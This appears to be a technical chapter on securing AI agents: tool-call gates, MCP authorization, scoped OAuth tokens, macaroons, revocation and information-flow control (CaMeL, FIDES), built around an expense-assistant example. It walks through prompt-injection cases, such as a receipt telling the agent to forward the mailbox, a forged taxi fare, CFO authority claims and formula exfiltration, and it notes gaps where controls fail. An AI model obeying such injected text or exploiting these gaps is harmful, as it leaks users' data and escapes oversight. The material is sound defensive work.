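Unlike the kernel or the processor, the software that runs the agent can check a claim's contents, because each tool call reaches it in a fixed form. To submit October's claim, the expense assistant's model outputs the tool name `submit_claim` and labelled values such as the month and the total. Ordinary code can read those values and allow or block the call.

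### From the list of tools to the result

A call to an MCP tool goes through five stages, and a check has different information at each one:

| Stage | What happens | What a check can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The software asks each server for its tools and puts the list in the model's context | the agent's role; each tool's name, description and argument types |
| Selection | The model names a tool | the chosen tool and the steps before it |
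| Arguments | The model fills in the values | the month, the total and the lines of the claim |
| Dispatch | The software sends the call to the tool's server | the destination and the record of earlier calls |
| Result | The server replies, and the software adds the reply to the context | the returned text, before the model reads it |

A check at discovery can remove a `send_mail` tool, but it can't enforce the £500 ceiling because there is no claim to inspect yet. A check on the result comes too late to stop a payment, but it can still keep a salary letter out of the model's context.

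The check can run inside the agent's software or in a gateway between the agent and its tools. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 28 July 2026 version of MCP requires headers that show a gateway which tool an agent is calling. A gateway that reads only the tool's name can block `send_mail`, but it must also read the arguments to enforce the £500 ceiling.

### Forbidding a tool, refusing the call or hiding the tool

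A developer can keep an agent away from a tool by forbidding it in the prompt, by refusing the call when the model makes it, or by leaving the tool off the list the model sees. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared forbidding tools in the prompt with hiding them from the model. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools for services such as Stripe and GitHub, and tagged each with a domain such as payments or analytics. The agent was given 200 tasks that tempted it to use a tool outside its own domain. Each task named the forbidden operation, only implied it, claimed special authority, or put a harmless request before the forbidden one.

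Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools per task when nothing was hidden. In one condition it got no guidance. In another, the prompt listed the tools it was allowed to use and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy between the agent and the registry removed every tool outside the agent's domain. The models selected a forbidden tool in these shares of the tasks:

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
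|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of the tasks with such claims when it had no guidance and in 22% when it had the allowlist. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to refund $5,000. Without guidance, the model chose Stripe's refund tool.

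The zeros follow from the design. Let $V$ be the set of tools on the model's list and $F$ the set of forbidden tools. The model has to choose a tool $t$ from $V$, and the proxy ensures that

$$V \cap F = \varnothing,$$

so $t$ can't be in $F$, whichever model is choosing. Running the 200 tasks could not have produced any other figure unless the proxy was broken. The guarantee does depend on correct tags and on an honest record of the agent's role. It also requires the software to reject names that aren't on the list, because a model can invent a tool's name or copy one from injected text. Uppala's proxy therefore checks permission again when a call arrives.

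The percentages for prompting call for more caution, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool even when declining was the right response. In a second experiment, models could decline, and the permitted tools couldn't satisfy 100 of the requests. Given only the allowlist, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of these cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These requests differed from the adversarial ones, but the result suggests that forced choice raised Haiku's violation rate considerably. All three models are small, and larger ones may obey an allowlist more often, but an administrator still couldn't know in advance how often a particular model would ignore it.

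Hiding tools had mixed effects on ordinary work. On 140 permitted requests, Llama's success rate was 77.9% with the prompt and 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% with the prompt to 48.6% with the proxy. The proxy itself refused none of the permitted calls, and its median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds.

The tool list can also change during a task. Iyer and Babu treat showing the agent a tool as granting temporary authority to use it, so a high-risk tool appears only once the software has recorded the facts that authorise it. In their example, a tool for sending email stays hidden until the recipient is confirmed. The expense assistant's `submit_claim` could likewise appear only after the employee has confirmed the draft. Only a trusted step, such as a confirmation screen, may record that confirmation, because the defence failed when Iyer and Babu let injected text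 forge such a record.

### Conditions on arguments

Hiding tools doesn't limit how an agent uses the ones it can see. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy language that does. Each rule in a Progent policy names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a permitted recipient. Progent handles every call in the same way:

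1. It collects the rules for the tool in question.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules first, and blocks the call if the conditions of one are met.
3. It then tests the "allow" rules, and lets the call through unchanged if the conditions of one are met.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

By default, a blocked agent gets a message that explains the refusal and tells it to continue the task another way. A rule can instead stop the agent or prompt the user.

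Writing a policy by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. The policy may have to change later. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs more tools. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent receives both Alice's legitimate request and the malicious instruction as text returned by a tool.

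Progent doesn't try to tell them apart. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the current policy $P$ allows. The language model can propose a new policy $P'$, but the new policy takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds a single new recipient. Restricting Slack messages to Alice passes the test, but adding a tool for sending email needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, compares the policies by looking for a call that $P'$ would allow and $P$ would block. An injection may therefore corrupt the proposal, but it can't make a wider policy pass as a narrower one.

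Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two collections of simulated tasks with planted injections. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers work such as banking, travel and email, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these runs the researchers automatically approved every policy change that widened the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the figures don't measure the benefit of approval. The first policy alone cut AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, which is encouraging, though real work may be less predictable than a benchmark.

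*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside appraisal, points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them. Progent also covers only tool calls. An injected message could still make the expense assistant give the employee a false summary of her spending, because a summary doesn't require a tool call.

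The tool calls Progent can check also depend on how a developer installs it. Running it as a proxy requires no changes to the agent, but Progent then can't check built-in tools whose calls don't pass through the proxy. It can check those too if the developer adds a few lines of code to run it as a library inside the agent's software.

### The expense assistant's rule

The pseudo-code below shows how the rule for submitting the claim might look. It omits the rules for reading receipts and editing the spreadsheet.

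```
forbid send_mail and delete_mail, whatever the arguments

allow submit_claim(employee, month, lines, total) when
    employee is the signed-in user
    month is "2026-10"
    total is at most 500
    total equals the sum of the lines
    each line has its own receipt on file for the same amount
    no earlier claim for this month has gone through
    the signed-in user has confirmed these exact lines

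deny every other call and return the reason
```

Suppose the assistant submits a claim for £380. The month is right, the total is below the ceiling and equals the sum of the lines, and every line has a receipt. There is no earlier October claim, and the employee has confirmed the figures on a screen that the model can't operate. The gate sends the claim.

If the hotel's message causes the model to add the £90 taxi fare, the total is £470, which is still below £500, and the sum is correct. But no receipt matches the taxi line, so the gate rejects the call and returns that reason to the model, without the employee having to spot the fare herself.

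Progent's language can express the first three conditions. The others need software that can add up the lines, look up receipts and remember earlier events. That software also has to record the receipt amounts independently of the model, because otherwise an injected instruction could change both the claim and the record. A convincing forged taxi receipt would still pass these checks, so the employee would have to notice that she hadn't taken a taxi.

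### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The limit of one claim, like many other sensible limits, depends on what the agent has already done. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Dogwood, a policy language for such rules. According to AWS's documentation, a Dogwood condition can look for an earlier event within a time window by its action, by who performed it and by its inputs or outputs. It can also link that event to the current request. A rule could therefore allow the assistant to submit only the claim that the employee confirmed.

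Such rules fail if some actions never enter the record. Strands Box, a sandbox that AWS released in October 2026, tries to prevent this by giving the agent only one way out. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes how it works:

1. The macOS sandbox, Seatbelt, confines the agent and blocks other routes to files and the network.
2. The agent's actions pass through four checkpoints. One interpreter runs its shell commands and another runs its Python code, while a broker relays its calls to MCP servers and a gateway carries its other connections.
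3. Each checkpoint asks a single Dogwood engine for permission. The engine denies anything that no rule permits.
4. All four checkpoints write to a shared event log, which the engine uses for later decisions.

Because the log is shared, a rule can block web requests after the agent reads a folder of customer data, whether it uses a shell command or a Python script. Other rules could let an agent publish code only after its tests pass, or limit its payments to $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt within that time returns an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can wait instead of looking for a way around it.

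An administrator could easily create a gap in the log by accident. If she grants the agent a folder directly in the configuration file, the operating system enforces the folder's boundary, but reads and writes inside it don't reach the policy engine or the log. The rule about customer data then wouldn't apply to that folder. The log can also become a risk, because tool call histories contain sensitive data and need a retention policy, according to InfoQ.

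Strands Box also requires users to trust more code than a plain sandbox does, including two interpreters and the software that intercepts network traffic. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design, acknowledges that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively. The code is still far from Anderson's ideal of a monitor small enough to analyse completely. Brooker also says that Dogwood policies can look hard to read, and suggests letting coding agents write them. Users would then have to check policies they might not have been able to write themselves. The product is an early preview for recent Macs, so little is known about how it performs in practice.

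Rules that depend on earlier actions also need a record covering the whole period to which the rule applies. AWS's documentation describes conditions that match events recorded for the current session. If the expense assistant's log restarted with each session, the assistant could submit one October claim on Monday and another on Tuesday. The claims system should therefore enforce the monthly limit as well.

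*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sends each tool call to a central server, which can consider the agent's identity, the arguments, the target address and the session's history before it allows the call, denies it or asks a person. The paper reports no tests against attacks. Ji and colleagues write rules about the steps that led to a call. In a smart home, for example, a rule may let the agent open the front door when the owner asks but not when the agent has just read a guest's message. Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their benchmarks succeeded.

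### Permissions on calendars, flights and web pages

When rules are written for tools, each tool that can reach the same data needs its own rule. The employee's October messages, for example, might be available through a mail search, a function that opens a message and a webmail page. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days. A permission allows an action on part of the tree, such as reading the entries for June 2026.

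Suppose an agent asks a calendar for all events from 1 January to 15 February 2026:

1. The application's own code translates the call into the permissions it needs. It can list the 46 days or round up to January and February.
2. AC4A subtracts the permissions that the user has granted. If she has allowed only January, February remains.
3. AC4A allows the call only if nothing remains. Here it refuses, and its dashboard shows her that February is missing.

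If the call needs the set of resources $N$ for an action, and the user has granted $H_1, \dots, H_k$ for that action, the condition for access is

$$N \setminus (H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_k) = \varnothing.$$

The same permissions work for an agent that uses a web browser. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A covers the parts it may not use, based on a configuration file that links parts of the page to resources and actions. In a demonstration with Outlook's web calendar, permission to read June events made them visible but left the button for saving a new event covered. The researchers also had an agent book a flight on Expedia. It could search for flights but needed a further permission to book its choice and another to read the credit card details.

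These demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real sites, but not how well it resists attack. AC4A relies on each application's translation and can't verify it. If the calendar's code reports that a call needs only January when it also reads February, AC4A will allow the call from an agent that has access only to January. On web pages, any element that the configuration file doesn't mention stays visible, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Sharma and Grossman wrote their Outlook configuration without Microsoft's involvement, so a redesign of the page could expose the calendar without anyone noticing.

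AC4A's permissions also can't include conditions on amounts. To allow purchases below $200, an application would have to define those purchases as a separate resource. For the expense assistant, AC4A could limit reading to October's hotel messages, however the assistant opens them, but the £500 ceiling would still need a rule like the one above.

### What a tool-call check can miss

A rule can only be as precise as the arguments it checks, so it does little to limit a shell tool. The command `python tidy.py`, for example, shows almost nothing about which files the script will delete. Coding agents can't do without such a tool. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that these agents run arbitrary code by design, because they have to test the programs they write by running them.

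One remedy is to leave those programs to the operating system's sandbox. Another is to replace the shell with something that reveals each operation. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes Rex, which runs scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the computer. To open a file or contact a server, a script has to use Rex's own functions, which check a policy before making the system call. A script that is allowed to read a log but not delete it gets an error if it tries to delete it. Rex suits jobs such as inspecting settings or restarting a service, but it is less useful to a coding agent that must run a project's existing tests, which are unlikely to be in Rhai.

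A check can also fail because a tool's label is wrong. In Uppala's design, a payment tool tagged "analytics" would pass both of the proxy's checks, and his threat model excludes attackers who plant malicious descriptions in the registry. Ji and colleagues assume tools come from a trusted supplier. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. Rules they wrote by hand stopped all of these attacks.

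A false description can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool, because the software puts the description in the model's context when it discovers the tool, and the description can contain an injected instruction. Administrators should therefore label each tool by what it does in tests, not by what its supplier claims, and should review it again whenever its description changes. A change to the tool's code won't trigger this review if the description stays the same.

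Finally, a permitted call can cause harm later, through another program. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that alters Prettier, a code formatter stored in the project folder, where the agent may write. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save runs the altered code outside the sandbox. The alteration may not appear in the project's usual list of changes. NVIDIA recommends blocking an agent's writes to configuration files wherever they are, since these files often cause programs to run outside the sandbox, but that rule would not cover Prettier's code, which is not a configuration file.

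The expense assistant's spreadsheet edits can have delayed effects. If it copies a hotel's name into a cell and the "name" begins with an equals sign, the spreadsheet program may treat it as a formula. Some formulas fetch a web address and can include other cells' contents in it. The assistant's call would look like an ordinary edit, and the finance clerk's computer would send the request when she opened the file. A rule that lets the assistant write only numbers, dates and plain text would prevent this, provided the tool stores the text so that the spreadsheet program can't interpret it as a formula.

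## Issuing limited credentials and withdrawing them

The expense assistant's own software can enforce rules only on the employee's laptop. Her mail and the claims system run on other computers, which have to accept or refuse requests themselves. The mail service receives each request with an access token, a string from which it can work out whose mailbox the request concerns, which operations the token permits and when it expires. The service has no information about the assistant's task, which is to collect October's receipts, so a token that permits reading mail works for the salary letter as well as for the hotel receipt.

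Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. An attacker who copies one can use it from another computer until it expires.

### How an OAuth grant works

Agents often get their tokens through OAuth. Suppose the assistant needs to read the employee's mail:

1. The assistant's software, which OAuth calls the client, opens a page at the authorization server, the system that issues tokens for the mail service. The request gives the client's identifier and a scope, such as `mail.read`. It also includes the hash of a random secret that the software has just generated.
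2. The employee signs in on that page and approves the scope. The assistant never receives her password.
3. The authorization server sends a short-lived code to the software through her browser.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token, and sends the random secret to prove that it made the original request. Someone who intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
5. The software attaches the token to every request. The mail service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the operation.
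6. When the token expires, perhaps after an hour, the software can get another without asking the employee, provided the authorization server also issued a refresh token.

A one-hour token limits how long a thief can use it, but the grant behind it may last for months.

### What MCP requires

The 28 July revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to MCP servers that an agent reaches over the web. If a request has no token, a protected server responds with the location of its authorization details and should list the scopes the request needs. The client must name the MCP server the token is for, both when requesting the user's approval and when collecting the token. Each server must reject tokens meant for a different server.

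This matters if one of the servers is dishonest. A currency converter that receives a token from the expense assistant might try the same token on the mail server, which must refuse it. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) says the July revision turned lessons from earlier failures of this kind, including confused deputies, into firm requirements. The protection still depends on the authorization server, which can tie a token to one MCP server only if it supports that feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026, security considerations).

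The rules also leave several gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment, which often means a long-lived key in a settings file. If a remote server doesn't specify the scopes for a request, the client requests every scope the server advertises. That list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a careless developer could include everything.

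Permissions can also build up. When an agent with read-only access to files tries to change one, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client should then request a new token that covers that scope and every scope it requested before, so that it keeps the access it still needs. Nothing in this procedure removes the extra scope after the agent has changed the file.

*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, would keep such additions within limits fixed at the start of the task. Anything broader would need a newly authorised task. Silverlock also points out that MCP's authorization rules don't set limits for each tool or argument, so the agent's software or the tool server still has to enforce the £500 ceiling.

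### Whose credentials the agent should use

A company can give an agent access to a service in several ways:

| What the agent holds | What the service can tell | What a thief could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own login | which account the request uses | anything she can | disabling it locks her out too |
| A separate agent account | which agent is asking | anything the agent's account allows | the agent may have access that the person instructing it lacks |
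| A token for one task | the agent, the employee and the permitted operations | the task's operations, until it expires | someone has to define the task |
| A placeholder for a secret that a broker holds | whatever the broker's credential shows | nothing without access to the broker | the broker holds many secrets |

Microsoft recommended giving agents their own identities in guidance from July 2026, partly because investigators otherwise can't tell who authorised an action. But an agent with its own identity can accumulate rights. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it only needs to find problems. The team later wants the agent to fix problems too, and grants it a broader role than intended instead of redesigning its permissions.

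An agent account with broad rights also creates an opening for employees. Someone who can't read a contract could ask an agent that can. Silverlock's design prevents this by combining three sets of permissions. If $T$ is what the approved task template allows, $U$ is what the user may do and $S$ is what the agent service may do, the task can have at most

$$C = T \cap U \cap S.$$

Suppose the template for expense claims covers October's receipts and one submission. The employee can access client contracts, but $C$ excludes them because they aren't in $T$. $C$ also excludes other people's mail, which the agent service may be able to read, because that access isn't in $U$.

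The company can issue this limited authority through OAuth token exchange, in which software presents one token and receives a narrower one. The new token can name both the employee and the agent acting for her. Silverlock recommends that the token expire no later than the task does. Microsoft's guidance also favours temporary permissions, but it attaches them to a stable agent identity because a new identity for every task would make agents harder to manage.

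Standards for agent identity are still developing. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents. The paper set no requirements, and NIST invited comments on it until April.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

With a credential broker, the agent never holds a working credential, not even a narrow token. The broker runs outside the agent's sandbox and stores the real token, while the agent has a placeholder such as `MAIL_TOKEN`. When the agent sends a request, the broker checks the destination and the operation, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. If the hotel's message tricks the assistant into revealing its credentials, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

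The attacker could still tell the assistant to read the salary letter through the broker. Hiding the secret doesn't prevent its misuse while the agent is running, as is also true of a signing key in a secure processor. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter system, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description.

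Another defence is to make a stolen token useless by itself. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, binds a token to a cryptographic key, which the software must use to sign a proof for every request. Silverlock would keep the key in the agent's software, where the model can't reach it. But he notes that the proof covers only the request's type and address, not its contents. A separate check therefore has to examine the amount of a claim and make sure it doesn't change before the request goes out.

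### Macaroons

An agent that passes part of its work to a sub-agent should pass on less access than it has. With ordinary tokens, it usually has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, are tokens that the holder can add limits to without asking anyone.

They rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key $K$:

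1. The service issues a token with the text $t$, "read the employee's mail", and the code $s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, t)$. The employee's mail program receives both.
2. The mail program adds the limit $c_1$, "only October 2026", and computes $s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$. It gives the assistant $t$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but keeps $s_0$.
3. The assistant wants a sub-agent to read one hotel's receipts. It adds $c_2$, "only messages from hotel.example", and computes $s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$. The sub-agent gets the three pieces of text and $s_2$.

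When the sub-agent uses the token, the mail service starts from $K$ and recomputes each code. If the last code matches $s_2$, the service checks that the request satisfies both limits. The sub-agent can't delete $c_2$, because the shortened token needs the code $s_1$, which it can't recover from $s_2$. It can add a third limit in the same way as the others.

The assistant still has $s_1$, so the hotel limit restricts only the sub-agent. The mail service also has to refuse any token containing a limit it can't interpret. The mathematics can't correct a poor choice of limits. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes a system that combines macaroons with software that selects the scope by its meaning. The tokens stop the scope from growing as agents pass them on, but the software may have selected too broad a scope to begin with.

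### How a limit disappears between systems

In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, and the agent's software correctly records the permitted content and recipient. But the mail service's most specific permission is a general right to send mail, so the system issues a credential with that right. When the service receives a request to send the summary to Bob, it finds that the credential is genuine and covers sending mail, and delivers the summary. Each component applies its own rules correctly, but the user's restriction is lost when the credential is issued.

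They express what should hold as a containment condition. Let $P$ be the policy the user approved and $[\![P]\!]$ the effects it allows. $M(P)$ stands for the credentials and checks that implement the policy, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ for everything those controls let through. The function $\alpha$ describes these effects in the policy's own terms. The condition is

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

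Here the right-hand side contains only "send $S$ to Alice". The left-hand side also contains "send $S$ to Bob" and "send a contract to Alice", so the condition fails even if the agent never sends either message. An implementation that blocked all mail would satisfy the condition but be useless for this task.

Software can check the condition if the policy and the tools' effects are written in a simple enough formal language and nothing can bypass the controls. The check also needs an accurate list of each tool's effects, which developers have to update when the tool changes.

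The expense assistant's `mail.read` scope loses limits in the same way, because it covers the whole mailbox. The broker or the mail tool therefore has to apply the permission table's limits before the request leaves. The assistant must not hold the token, or it could bypass those limits.

### When valid tokens exceed a shared limit

Even a perfectly translated limit can fail when several agents share it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the job to two purchasing agents. Each receives permission to buy one item and stays within that limit, but together they buy two.

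Asking both agents to check a shared total first doesn't fix this. Agent A could read that one purchase remains, and agent B could read the same figure before A has finished buying. The system has to check the total and reserve the purchase in one indivisible step:

1. Agent A requests the right to buy one item. The system finds that one remains and reduces the count to zero before it handles any other request.
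2. Agent B makes the same request, finds zero and can't buy.
3. If A's purchase definitely fails, the system can raise the count to one again.

A timeout makes step 3 harder, because A doesn't know whether the shop received the order. Each attempt at the same purchase should carry the same identifier, so that a shop that supports this can recognise and ignore repeats. Databases and payment systems have long used such identifiers, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. For instance, if a £380 claim times out, the expense assistant might split it into claims for £200 and £180, and the claims system would treat both as new. The original £380 should stay reserved until someone establishes what happened to the first claim.

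### What revocation can and cannot stop

Withdrawing a permission affects what the agent does next. Its effect on earlier work depends on how far that work has gone:

| Situation | What revoking the agent's access does |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read a message yet | blocks the read |
| The message is already in the model's context or a saved file | nothing to the copy |
| The agent has submitted a claim | nothing, unless the claims system can cancel it |
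| A recipient has received the agent's email | nothing |
| A request has timed out | blocks a retry, but doesn't show whether the original succeeded |

Revocation may not take effect immediately, because many services check a token's digital signature and expiry time themselves, without asking the authorization server whether the token is still valid. If someone revokes a one-hour token after ten minutes, such a service could accept it for another fifty. Shorter expiry times reduce this delay but require more frequent renewals. The company must also revoke the refresh token, because otherwise the agent can use it to get a new access token.

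Sub-agents make withdrawing credentials harder still. If the employee stops the expense assistant, the tokens it passed to sub-agents should stop working too. But a sub-agent that reads receipts might also be working for a colleague whose grant is still valid. Zhou and Zhang cite VERA, which records these relationships as a graph and keeps a shared agent's access while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains.

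Companies often never revoke an agent's access at all. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes Microsoft's 2026 threat report on agents that accumulate access "that's rarely revoked". In its July guidance, Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent and to confirm that its tokens stop working. It also warns against giving several agents the same secret, because that makes revocation slow and incomplete.

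### Narrowing access while the agent works

Some vendors now let companies restrict an agent's session without changing the employee's own permissions. The accounts below come from the vendors and don't include independent tests.

Snowflake, which hosts company databases, has released Restricted Session Scopes, which limit agents' permissions. An administrator can set a limit for all agents on the company's account or for those working for one user, and users can set a stricter limit for their own sessions with Snowflake's coding agent. These limits can only remove permissions. In Snowflake's example, agents can read data throughout the account but write only to a test database, and they can't take on the role that reveals masked personal data, even if the user has that role.

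Such an agent can't delete production records, but it can still read a lot of data that it might disclose. The ceiling also applies only to sessions that Snowflake identifies as an agent's. Snowflake can recognise its own agents, but an outside agent has to declare itself through OAuth or use a special type of account. An agent that connects with an employee's ordinary login might therefore avoid the ceiling.

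In October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that change an agent's access during a task. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* reports that under Dynamic Permissions, an agent starts with no standing rights and receives only those its task needs, never more than its user has. These rights can shrink or expire as the work proceeds. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) describes two other controls. Dynamic Agent Risk continuously assesses the agent from evidence such as its configuration, its network activity and signs that its actions no longer match what the user wanted. Dynamic Conditional Access then applies restrictions, such as blocking writes while still allowing reads, cutting network connections or stopping the agent.

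In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but lets it continue reviewing them. This is less drastic than shutting the agent down, and the employee keeps her own access. However, the system has to recognise the problem before it can respond, and removing approval permission does little good if the attacker wants data that the agent can still read and send out.

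The false £90 taxi fare would be harder to detect than Microsoft's example. The expense assistant is supposed to submit claims, so this one might not raise its risk score.

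## Controlling where data goes after the agent has read it

An agent allowed to read and send mail can leak it without violating either permission. Suppose the company relaxes the expense assistant's permission table so that the assistant can search the whole mailbox for receipts from small hotels and email the finance clerk a summary of the claim. A hotel's receipt then arrives with a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. The assistant's token covers both searching and sending, so if the assistant followed the instruction, the mail service would carry out both requests.

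A rule that allows mail only to the clerk would stop that message, but the assistant could still paste part of the salary letter into the summary. Whether the clerk is a suitable recipient depends on where the contents came from. Information-flow control therefore labels data when the agent reads it, copies the labels to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

### Withholding data in advance

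Data doesn't need to be tracked if the agent never receives it. According to Zhou and Zhang, AirGapAgent limits the private data supplied to a conversation. For the expense assistant, separate software could select October's receipts and pass only those to the model. If that software works only from the employee's request, text in a receipt can't widen the selection, and nothing the hotel writes can make the model reveal a salary letter it never received.

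The protection depends on selecting the right data, because a selection that is too narrow omits a receipt and one that is too broad includes the salary letter. Withholding also doesn't help with data that the agent needs for one recipient but must keep from another. If the claims system requires the employee's bank details, the assistant must have access to them, and another safeguard must stop it from sending them to the hotel.

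### Labels and how they combine

Agent systems mostly use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written or changed it. A confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rule for combining labels. When software derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, it gives $z$ the join of their labels:

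$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The join is as strict as the inputs require. Anything based partly on untrusted data is untrusted, and anything based partly on secret data is secret. With lists of readers, the join keeps only the people who appear on both lists. If the employee and the hotel may read a receipt, and the employee and the personnel department may read the salary letter, a note based on both may go only to the employee:

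$$\{\text{employee}, \text{hotel}\} \cap \{\text{employee}, \text{personnel}\} = \{\text{employee}\}$$

As a deliberate precaution, the note carries the salary letter's restriction even if the model didn't use the letter, because software can't determine precisely which inputs influenced a language model's answer.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic rules for checking labels before a tool call:

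- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The rule can also require trusted arguments.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people whom its label lists as readers.

The second rule limits what a call can disclose, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction from triggering the call. Kolluri and colleagues allow a call to a tool that sends data if the call satisfies either rule, so a user can still ask the agent to message someone new.

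People sometimes need to relax a label. Declassification releases data that its confidentiality label would otherwise block, while endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. The amounts in October's claim come from hotels' messages, so a rule that required trusted arguments would block every claim the assistant tried to submit. When the employee confirms the lines on her screen, she endorses all of them, including the false £90 taxi fare if she overlooks it.

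### A receipt that asks for the mailbox

With these labels on an ordinary agent loop, the hotel's attack goes as follows:

1. The employee's request enters the context, which starts as trusted.
2. The mail search returns the hotel's receipt. The mail tool labels it untrusted and lists its sender and recipient as readers.
3. The software adds the receipt to the context, which becomes untrusted.
4. The model follows the hidden line, collects the mailbox and calls `send_mail` with the stranger's address.
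5. The call fails the trusted-action rule because the context is untrusted. It fails the permitted-flow rule because the stranger isn't a permitted reader of the salary letter. The software blocks it.

The same labels also block the honest summary, because by the time the assistant writes to the clerk, its context is untrusted and the clerk isn't a listed reader of the hotel's message. A context's label can only become stricter as data enters it, so one stranger's email can stop an agent from taking consequential actions for the rest of the task.

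### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to give one model the tools and another the untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the procedure:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the task.
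2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each tool's result in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, such as the total on a receipt, a second model reads the text and returns the value. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks the sources of every value and the restrictions on its use.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against the security policy.

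For the expense assistant, the planner might write something like this:

```
rows = []
for message in search_mail("receipt", month="2026-10"):
    total = ask_reader("total paid", message, type=number)
    rows.append([message.sender, message.date, total])
write_spreadsheet(rows)
send_mail(to=finance_clerk, body=rows)
```

The hidden line now reaches only the second model, which can't send mail. The program contains no call that forwards the mailbox, and nothing in the receipt can add one. The summary can go to the clerk because the decision to send it came only from the employee's request.

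The receipt could still cause the second model to return £230 instead of £140. The interpreter would label the number untrusted, but the label wouldn't show that the number was wrong. So the assistant would still need the earlier rule that compares each line of the claim with an independent record of the receipt.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's full name as "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Its "capabilities" are labels attached to data, not the tokens that Dennis and Van Horn designed.

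### FIDES lets the planner look when it must

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. Its planner chooses one step at a time and can change its plan after each result, whereas CaMeL's program must cover every branch in advance.

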